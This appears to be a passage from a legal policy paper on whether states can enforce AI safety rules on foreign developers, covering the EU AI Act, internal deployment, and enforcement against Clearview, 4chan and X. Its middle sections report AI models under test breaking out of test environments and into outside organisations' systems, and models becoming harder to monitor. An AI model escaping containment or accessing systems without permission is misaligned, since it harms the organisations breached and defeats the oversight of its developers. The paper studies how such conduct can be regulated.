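Lancieri and colleagues doubt that any Brussels effect will occur in AI. They argue that other countries have too much at stake to let the EU write their rules, and expect a fragmented system with occasional cooperation. Their argument is stronger for governments than for companies. The US government may refuse to adopt European safety rules and still be unable to stop an American developer from running one set of tests for all its customers. However, it could find other ways to penalize the developer for following EU rules.

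### Developers that stay away

A company that dislikes a condition of sale can comply with it, try to evade it or leave the market. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know governments can extend their laws in response. AI developers have often launched late in Europe or offered less there instead of leaving for good.

Meta is the clearest example. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there from using the multimodal versions, though Europeans could still download the text-only versions. Meta's main complaint at the time was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, so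 the episode is weak evidence of how it would respond to safety duties.

The licence also shows how hard it is to leave the EU market completely. It allowed people in Europe to use products that others had built with the multimodal models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a developer that wants to avoid becoming the provider must exclude the model's use in products meant for the EU, so a licence like Meta's would probably not be enough. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, but this did not take it out of the market or release it from the Act.

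Other companies have released AI products late in the EU. Google left the EU out when it released its chatbot Bard in 2023, then launched it there that July after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its AI features from the EU because of competition rules, but began offering them on iPhones there the following spring. Neither dispute was about how the company had trained a model. The two cases suggest that companies will usually release a product eventually in a market as large as the EU, sometimes after changing it.

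Companies are less likely to put up with costly requirements in a small state. Suppose that a small state, C, requires tests that would cost a company €30 million for each model, and that the company's profit in C is €10 million a year. If the company replaces its models every year, it will leave unless it has some other reason to run the tests. But if the EU already requires much the same tests, the company has paid for them, and complying in C costs little more than sending the results. C is therefore better off copying the EU's requirements, or accepting the reports that the company has written for the EU, than inventing its own requirements. C gives up some control over the standard but benefits from the influence of a much larger market.

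When a company stays out of the market, the condition of sale achieves less for AI safety than it would for pork. Once shops stop selling the banned pork, Californians who object to cruelty at least no longer pay for it. If a company withholds its model from C, people in C lose a useful product, but the untested model still exists in B. Someone elsewhere can use it to design a pathogen, and the disease can spread to C. The ban protects C against some harms, such as bad advice to local users, but it helps against the worst ones only if enough developers would rather change their training than lose the market.

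## Do the rules reach a model that is never released?

A company that uses its model only in-house sells nothing in C, so C has no sale to attach conditions to. The EU faced the same problem in 2026, and its regulators and many lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act solves it.

Developers routinely use models that the public does not have. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Other models are never released. Internal deployment begins after building and testing, when the developer starts using a model inside the company, for example to write code or design experiments. The legal argument depends heavily on this distinction between development and use.

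Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why an unreleased model can be more dangerous than a public one. Companies often give their researchers a version that complies with any request, without the refusals they train into the public version. They may also let it read private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. Few outsiders could notice if it misbehaved. A public model has millions of users, as well as researchers and journalists looking for faults, but a regulator learns about an internal model mostly from the company. The regulator may be unable to demand the information it needs to decide whether to investigate until it has already opened an investigation.

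### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, an Anthropic model under test also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

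At least one of the models was therefore the kind that market-access rules are least able to reach. The incidents also weaken the argument that such a model can hurt outsiders only if someone steals it. Zhang Ying (2026) writes in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu that safety experts who investigated found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If so, a rule about risk assessment during training would have been relevant two months before the break-in became public.

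### From questions to possible proceedings

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests for information in August to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of released models. The Commission did not write to every provider about safety because it had already been in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

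On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss loss-of-control incidents and the difficulty of monitoring models. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also said that day that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

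In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules, but she named no companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Press accounts differ on when the formal requests reached the two companies, and Virkkunen's public statements do not settle it. Zhang lists them among the recipients in August, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October.

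In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

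Formal proceedings would give the companies their first proper chance to argue that the Act does not apply. The procedural rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August and cover companies' written replies to preliminary findings and their access to the Commission's file. A company could challenge any Commission fine in the EU's courts.

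### Four routes into the Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface and tools. Pistillo finds four possible ways to bring an internal system under Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope:

1. The Act covers a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The company from A arguably does this if it gives an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin.
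2. The Act also covers a provider that places a system on the market by supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. Another EU regulation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and Pistillo suggests that the AI Act could mean the same.
3. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, is covered if it is established or located in the EU. The Dublin office could qualify wherever the company built the system.
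4. Providers and deployers outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use the system's output. The company might run an automated researcher in B, for instance, and send the results to Dublin for its staff to build on.

The first route is the most natural reading of the text. Pistillo has doubts about the second because "placing on the market" does not ordinarily describe a company using its own tool, and because this reading would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". The third is of limited help to the Commission because the duties to assess systemic risk and protect the weights fall on a model's provider, and a company that is only a deployer has much lighter duties.

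All four require some connection to the EU beyond the danger itself. A company could avoid most of them by keeping its internal systems and their results away from its European offices. If the company in the example has no staff in Europe and uses its model only in A and B, none of the four is likely to apply.

### From a system to the model inside it

Even if an internal system is covered, the Commission would also have to show that the model is covered, because the duties that matter most here apply to general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place such models on the market, but it mentions putting into service only for systems. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

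Zhang reads these provisions together and finds a structural gap. The legislators had a finished product in mind, so a developer can argue that an unreleased model with dangerous abilities is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

Pistillo tries to close the gap with recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A bare model can do little until someone connects it to tools and gives it permissions, so most models that do useful work inside a company are already part of a system. If the engineers in Dublin start using the coding agent, the company has put a system into service in the EU. Under the recital, the model inside it then counts as placed on the market, and the model's provider would owe the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

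He also argues that the opposite reading has a strange result: the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the most capable general-purpose model. That is a good reason to prefer his reading where the text is unclear, but the legislators may have left a gap, and a court need not fill it.

The argument's larger weakness is that it relies on a recital, as the EU's copyright rule for training abroad does. Pistillo mentions in a footnote that Recital 97 also contains an exception, which is less helpful to his argument. Under it, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

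Whether this exemption applies depends on what the model does. A model that sorts the company's invoices is surely exempt. One that writes much of the code for a public chatbot, or helps to train its successor, is arguably essential to a product. A model that researchers use to try out ideas is harder to classify, and the company itself would describe that use to the Commission.

### Research and testing

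The Act has two exemptions for research, which people often confuse. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer makes and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. A general-purpose model is useful for many things, so a developer will rarely have built it for science alone. Recital 25 also mentions "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that it differs from scientific research. To separate the two, he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research, and scaling up a production process as product-oriented research.

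By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, as would much of the work on how models compute their answers. Using a model to make the company's training more efficient would be product-oriented, so the Act would still cover it.

Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the GDPR has a broad notion of scientific research that includes privately funded work. Results from basic research can also end up in a product within a year. But on his reading, OpenAI cannot bring a model within the exemption merely by calling it a "research model". The Commission would have to ask what the company built it for and how its staff used it.

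If the reference to controlled conditions means that research must be contained to count as scientific, a developer whose model reached outside systems, as in the summer's incidents, may find it harder to rely on the exemption. The developer could reply that it had reasonable controls and that an experiment is still science when one of them fails. The chemicals guidance partly supports that reply, because it includes the question of whether there are procedures to minimise or control exposure.

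The research exemption in Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act. Pistillo's memorandum, written before the incidents, does little to counter this argument. He thinks the Act covers much internal use, but probably not research and testing before a model's first use inside the company.

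The article does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A model that leaves a simulated environment without permission does not fit this definition well, because the developer never meant to test it in the real world.

The Commission might do better to ask when testing ended and use began. If OpenAI's staff already relied on the research model in their daily work when the incident happened, the company may have put it into service, at least if some of those staff were in the EU. The exemption would then have ended before the test. If the company was still deciding whether anyone should use the model, the exemption probably applies.

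Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. This is sound advice, because much depends on facts about staff and use that a company may not have recorded for this purpose. But the Commission would not necessarily win. A court may hesitate to uphold a large fine based on a recital and a disputed definition, since companies should be able to tell in advance what the law requires.

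### Models on sale and models that stay inside

There is much less to dispute if the developer has already released the model. Pistillo warns against confusing a developer's duties before it releases a covered model with the question of whether a purely internal model is covered at all. A developer might, for example, have one model on sale in Europe, another due for release next spring and a research model that it will never release.

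The duties in Article 55 clearly apply to a model already on sale, including when the developer's staff use or modify it in-house. The Commission counts an updated version as the same model, so if an update breaks into someone's systems during a test, the developer can hardly argue that the model has not reached the market.

The model due next spring is a harder case. The Commission thinks that risk assessment should begin with the main training run, and companies that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Yet Article 2(8) exempts development before release. These positions can be reconciled if the developer has to account for the earlier work once the model is released. But if it cancels the release after a bad accident, it may never have to account for that work. Exempting unreleased products makes sense for a defective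 toaster, which is harmless if it is never sold, but much less sense for a model that caused harm during development.

The duties apply to the research model only if Pistillo's reading is correct. Even if a court accepted that reading, the regulator might learn little about the model. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market, while the main document covering internal systems is the company's general safety framework.

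The incidents may not fit into just one of these groups. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to several models, of which the research model had the broadest confirmed role. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. A likely example would be an incident that involved only unreleased models. OpenAI told the AI Office about this incident, so the Commission has not yet had to deal with a developer that stays silent.

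### Harm in Europe as a way back in

Stanciuc relates that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had breached any organisations in the EU. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers assert that AI systems attacked European computer systems.

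So far, the evidence for the Commission's effects-based reading consists of its questions and remarks by unnamed people, and it has not set out the legal argument in a decision. Two versions of the argument seem possible, one stronger than the other.

If a model at a laboratory in California breaks into a company in Munich, the effects doctrine gives the EU a much better claim to regulate it than a mere risk would, because the harm is immediate and has already happened. But the doctrine concerns what the EU may regulate, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaching duties that the EU has enacted. The AI Act has no general clause on effects like South Korea's. Effects in Europe help to determine whether a risk counts as "systemic", but only once the Act applies to the model. The best textual support is again in recital 97, since it is hard to argue that an internal process that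 exposes Europeans' personal data doesn't affect their rights, but this is a weak basis for a fine.

The other version starts from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Both companies must assess the risks of those models and secure them. If a research model can get out of a company's test environment, the Commission has reason to ask whether the same staff, computers and procedures protect the models on sale. The offence would be failing to assess or secure a covered model, and the incident would be evidence of that failure. The Commission would not have to prove that the Act covers the research model.

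The second argument seems much stronger to me. It fits the questions about changes in security practices, and it gives the Commission a reason to request details of the incidents even if Article 2(8) exempts the tests. But the Commission would have to connect the incident to a model on the market, and a developer might show that it keeps its research computers entirely separate.

Either approach could discourage the testing that the Act is supposed to encourage. A developer looking for dangerous abilities has to let a model try dangerous things, and may test or report less if a mishap can cost 3 percent of its turnover. The Commission can reduce this problem by penalising poor containment and concealment rather than alarming test results, and by being more lenient with developers that report promptly.

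### California's approach

California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, and must send the state confidential summaries of those risk assessments, normally every quarter. Starting to train a model is enough for the law to apply, so the state does not have to show that the company ever placed it on a market.

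California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's rules do, but its duties are modest. A developer must review its safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively." The law also does not specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between regular reports. California receives the company's summary without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify it. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters more for internal models because employees may be the only people who know about them.

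New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and requires them to register, so the state will know which companies to ask. But registration does not reveal which unreleased models a company has. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and weights, but they could enforce the rules only after a company had released a system to outsiders.

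Zhang expects lawmakers to move further towards regulating training itself, perhaps by creating a category of "quasi-provider" for companies whose models have not yet reached the market. Illinois already has a law that developing a model can trigger, though Zhang notes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin with deployment.

State C could copy California's wording, but it lacks the authority over the company from A that California has over the developers based there. C could, however, require any company that sells a frontier model there to assess and secure all the frontier models it trains, including those it keeps in-house. C would then not need a provision like recital 97, and a developer could not avoid the duty by labelling its strongest model as research.

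C would be on weaker legal ground than with an ordinary condition of sale, because it would be using the sale of one model to regulate another that never enters the country. It would have to justify the link by the risk that the internal model poses to people in C, which has been easier to do since the summer of 2026. It should also limit the duty to questions closely tied to that risk, such as containment, theft and serious incidents, and exclude the company's ordinary research. A developer with several products in C might well comply to avoid losing that market. The rule would not affect a developer that sells no models in C.

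## What happens when the developer has nothing in the country to seize?

A regulator can fine a company that has no office, staff or bank account in its country, but it may never collect the money. European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition system from scraped photographs, and 4chan, an American company that runs a message board. Neither trains frontier models, but it would be just as hard to collect from a developer that keeps its people and assets at home.

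### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview's software collects pictures of faces from websites and social media and converts each face into a string of numbers. A police officer can upload a photograph of a stranger and get back matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. The database holds tens of billions of images, many of them of Europeans, who never agreed to be in it. Five European regulators have fined the company for breaking data protection law:

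| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

Clearview's fines in Europe total roughly €100 million. The company appealed in Britain, but elsewhere it neither paid nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no place of business or customers in the EU.

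Several of the regulators had also ordered Clearview to delete the pictures. Its chief executive replied in 2022 that the company could not delete the French ones, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French. Clearview argues in its British appeal that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A developer would resist an order to retrain a model in the same way, because that order also targets the product itself. Austria's regulator imposed no fine and ordered Clearview only to delete one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*.

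### The British appeal

In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, had no power to fine Clearview, whose customers were foreign police forces and other government agencies. The regulator appealed and won on three of its four grounds in October 2025, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025).

The main dispute was over the part of the GDPR's territorial test that covers monitoring people's behaviour, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Clearview says it does not monitor anyone's behaviour. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring includes storing data to profile a person later and need not involve active "watchfulness", according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*. The judges also held that one company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that another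 company or agency carries out, so the law covered Clearview's searches even if only its customers were watching people. Working for foreign governments did not take a private company outside British law either.

The ruling on customers could bring an AI developer under state C's data protection law if a customer uses its model to track people there, even if the developer tracks no one itself. That law would not require the developer to test for dangerous abilities.

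Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19 to 21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, says the appeal must fail if Clearview loses on the first. If the appeal fails, the lower tribunal would still have to decide whether the company broke the law and deserved the fine, and the British authorities would then have to find assets to collect it from. More than four years after the regulator imposed the fine, the two sides are still arguing about jurisdiction to prescribe.

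### Going after the executives

It is easier for a company to keep its money at home than for its directors to avoid travelling abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it would look into making Clearview's directors personally liable. On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets EU countries add their own criminal penalties, and noyb relied on section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* explains. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and there is no public sign that they have charged anyone, despite the mention of charges in that headline.

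If they do, the executives will be in much the same position as Lieutenant Demons, whom Turkey could try because he landed in Constantinople. The United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under American law, and collecting public photographs generally isn't, so an executive who never visits Europe has little to fear. But an arrest warrant from even a middling country would be a serious nuisance for the head of a frontier developer, who meets customers, investors and ministers around the world.

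C should be careful about jailing engineers. Most people would think it unfair to jail an engineer for skipping a test that the engineer's own country did not require, and other governments could copy the method for worse reasons.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to many American services with no presence in the country (Taylor Wessing, *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments*, 2025). In spring 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000.

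Ofcom imposed the larger fines in March 2026. It fined 4chan £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for omissions in its terms of service. It also threatened a fine of £500 a day over the missing age checks, ending on 1 June at the latest, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, had already said that Ofcom's notices "create no legal obligations in the United States". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that he replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster when Ofcom sent payment details that summer.

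In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. They said its demands violated their rights to free speech and against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They later argued that only American courts could decide whether its orders had any legal effect in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because American law generally makes foreign governments and their agencies immune from lawsuits. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online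 Safety Act* (2026).

Ofcom won the case but is no closer to collecting its fines from 4chan. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands were constitutional or whether an American court would enforce the fines. He did note that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penalties at all.

On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. A report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) said that four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Two weeks earlier, Ofcom had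 told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that recovering fines from overseas sites without British assets was particularly challenging. Ofcom wants Parliament to let it seek court orders that cut off a site's British income, or block the site, for non-payment alone.

Fines have changed behaviour more often than they have brought in money. In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000, according to Ofcom (2026). Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He is not neutral, but this figure doesn't help his side. It shows that open defiance is unusual, though the other platforms may not fully comply.

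### Why fines stop at the border

The judge's remark about penalties reflects an old rule, which Chief Justice Marshall stated for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A foreign court that collected a fine would be using its own power to enforce another government's policy. English courts follow the same rule. In 1988 the Court of Appeal refused to help the United States recover a bail bond from a British man who had gone home while awaiting trial in Florida and stayed in Britain.

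Treaties have left the rule mostly intact. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers civil and commercial cases but excludes administrative matters, such as a regulator's fine. C could negotiate a treaty with A under which each collects the other's AI fines, but A has no safety law for training and little reason to agree.

Courts are more willing to enforce another jurisdiction's compensation awards than its penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a creditor had won a judgment in New York against a company director under a statute that made directors liable for the company's debts if they signed false statements about its finances. The director argued that this was a penalty, which Maryland courts could ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the statute punished a wrong against the public or gave a remedy to the injured person, and found that it did the latter.

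C could therefore let people injured by an untested model sue the developer, and those who won could try to collect in A. They would still have to satisfy A's courts that C's court had proper jurisdiction over the company, which again depends on the targeting tests. Nobody could sue over a skipped test or a badly guarded data centre until someone had been hurt, and the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any company could pay.

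A fine for breaking AI safety rules might raise fewer constitutional problems in the United States than Ofcom's fine against 4chan did. Ofcom was telling a forum how to handle its users' posts, whereas a duty to protect model weights from theft has little to do with speech. Rules that require a company to publish reports, or forbid it to publish weights, are closer to speech. But an American court could still refuse to collect an AI safety fine because it is a penalty, without ruling on the constitutional question.

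Clearview has behaved differently in its home courts, where it could not ignore privacy claims. To settle them, it offered a stake in the company to the people whose pictures it had collected, though they may not get much. An appeals court threw out the deal in 2026, partly because of its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

Most large AI developers have more to lose abroad than Clearview and 4chan do. Clearview sells mainly to American police, who don't care what it owes in Greece, and 4chan has no operations outside the United States. A developer with business customers in forty countries would have to explain an unpaid safety fine to all of them. The developers most like Clearview are those that keep their models in-house or work only for their own governments. Like Clearview, they could affect people in C without seeking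 customers there.

### Weights that anyone can download

If a company publishes its weights, even full compliance may come too late, because people in C will still have the copies they already downloaded.

In *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, an opinion article about the EU's AI Act, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that the Brussels effect depends on a commercial relationship that open models lack. A developer that gives its model away loses no revenue when Europeans stop using it, may have no assets in Europe, and cannot control where the files go after release. The article describes three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, as entirely beyond the EU's reach.

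Some developers of open-weight models do business in Europe. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, runs the shopping site AliExpress and sells cloud services there, so the EU has plenty of leverage over it. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, publish their models but also sell access to them, although they could give up their European customers more easily than Alibaba could. Other publishers of open weights, such as Mistral in Paris, are European. The problem is worst when an open model comes from a developer with no business or assets in the country.

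For such developers the AI Act is weaker on paper, too. The exemption for free and open-source models also frees their developers from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

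6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold. A newer model may well exceed it, and the Commission can designate one that doesn't. But a capable model can start out with no one in Europe for the AI Office to write to.

The licence exemption also relies on developers' own descriptions. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97 percent of Chinese open-source models carry permissive licences and 88 percent are accessible in the EU, but only 12 percent disclose basic information about their training data. Models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is premature to treat the missing disclosures as visible lawbreaking, as the article does. But the article is right that the Commission would struggle to verify what an absent developer says about its training.

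Open weights do let a regulator download and test the model without the developer's cooperation, which it would need to examine a closed one. But it can do this only after the model is public, when everyone else can download it too. C's duty to test during training was meant to find dangerous abilities while the developer could still decide not to release the model.

### Hosts and business users

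If C cannot reach the developer, it can regulate the people in C who supply or use the developer's model. For example, the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China and a few other rival countries.

The bill's sponsors worry more about Chinese influence than about how the models were tested. But even in the most powerful country in AI, politicians propose to deal with foreign models by giving orders to their own officials. C could go further and write the same condition into its contracts with private firms, which want the government's money.

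Clearview offers some evidence that pressure on users works. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview's software, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines. By 2024 Clearview said it had no customers in the EU. The regulators had helped close the European market to a company they could not force to pay, but Europeans' faces remained in its database, where American police could still search them.

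The AI Act places fewer duties on business users than it could. Suppose a company in Lyon adapts a Chinese open model to answer its customers' questions. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the adapted model only if the changes take more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model the size of V3, that would be over 10^24 operations, far more than a company needs to adapt a chatbot. The Chinese developer therefore remains the provider and bears the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, even though the AI Office may be unable to reach it. If the developer's licence had clearly excluded Europe, the French company could have become the provider when it put the model into a product.

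EU law deals with foreign goods more sensibly, by placing duties on the importer. A firm that imports toys must check that the foreign manufacturer has done a safety assessment, and the authorities can hold the firm responsible if it sells toys without one. The AI Act places similar duties on importers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not on importers of general-purpose models. C could fill that gap by requiring anyone who offers a foreign model commercially to first obtain the developer's test records or run equivalent tests.

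A small business could not afford the tests, so C should put the duty mainly on the large platforms that host models and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them. There are fewer of them, they have technical staff, and a single check could serve thousands of customers. The duty could even influence training, because a developer that wants its model on the big cloud platforms would have a reason to keep test records. But it might decide that a small country's platforms weren't worth the effort.

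A host can remove a file only from its own servers. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a public download link on 4chan. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Running it at a useful speed takes a costly server, so companies will often rent one from a cloud provider that C can regulate. But developers and hobbyists also make smaller versions that keep part of the original's ability and run on an ordinary computer.

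Rules for hosts and business users would therefore cover most of the ordinary economy. A bank or hospital in C would use tested models and have a local supplier to sue if one failed. The rules would do far less about the danger that led C to regulate training. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen needs to download the model only once, and can do that in a country with no such rules.

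## Have blocks and court orders changed what foreign developers do?

A state that cannot collect a fine may still be able to cut a company off from its users. It can order internet providers to block the company's site, press Apple and Google to drop its app from their local stores, or freeze any money the company keeps in the country. A court can also give orders to the company's local subsidiary, if it has one. Governments have tried all of these since 2023, mostly against AI chatbots, and the companies usually made some concessions within weeks. A few of the disputes were about training.

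### X in Brazil

The harshest of these measures was Brazil's 2024 suspension of X, Elon Musk's social network, in a dispute unrelated to AI. That year Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, and Musk complained that the court was trying to hold X's legal representative personally responsible, according to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*. Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024) says that Moraes suspended X nationwide on 30 August, citing its failure to appoint a new representative.

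Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of SpaceX, another Musk company. Starlink was not involved in the dispute over X's user accounts, but he treated the two companies as one economic group. In September he moved 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from their frozen bank accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

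X gave in about three weeks after the block began, when it named a new representative. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that X also blocked the accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais. Moraes let the platform return on 8 October. X did not say whether it might later restore any of the accounts.

It is hard to know which measure persuaded Musk. The block cut X off from its biggest market in Latin America (Sahmkow, 2024, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies*), while the freeze cost Starlink money and threatened its ability to take payments. Freezing an affiliate's accounts can be criticized for punishing investors who own no part of the company in dispute. That objection became weaker for Musk's AI business in 2026, when SpaceX, which runs Starlink, bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. A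 state in a dispute over Grok could now more easily justify going after Starlink's local income.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it blocked Italian visitors itself within about a day and negotiated with the regulator.

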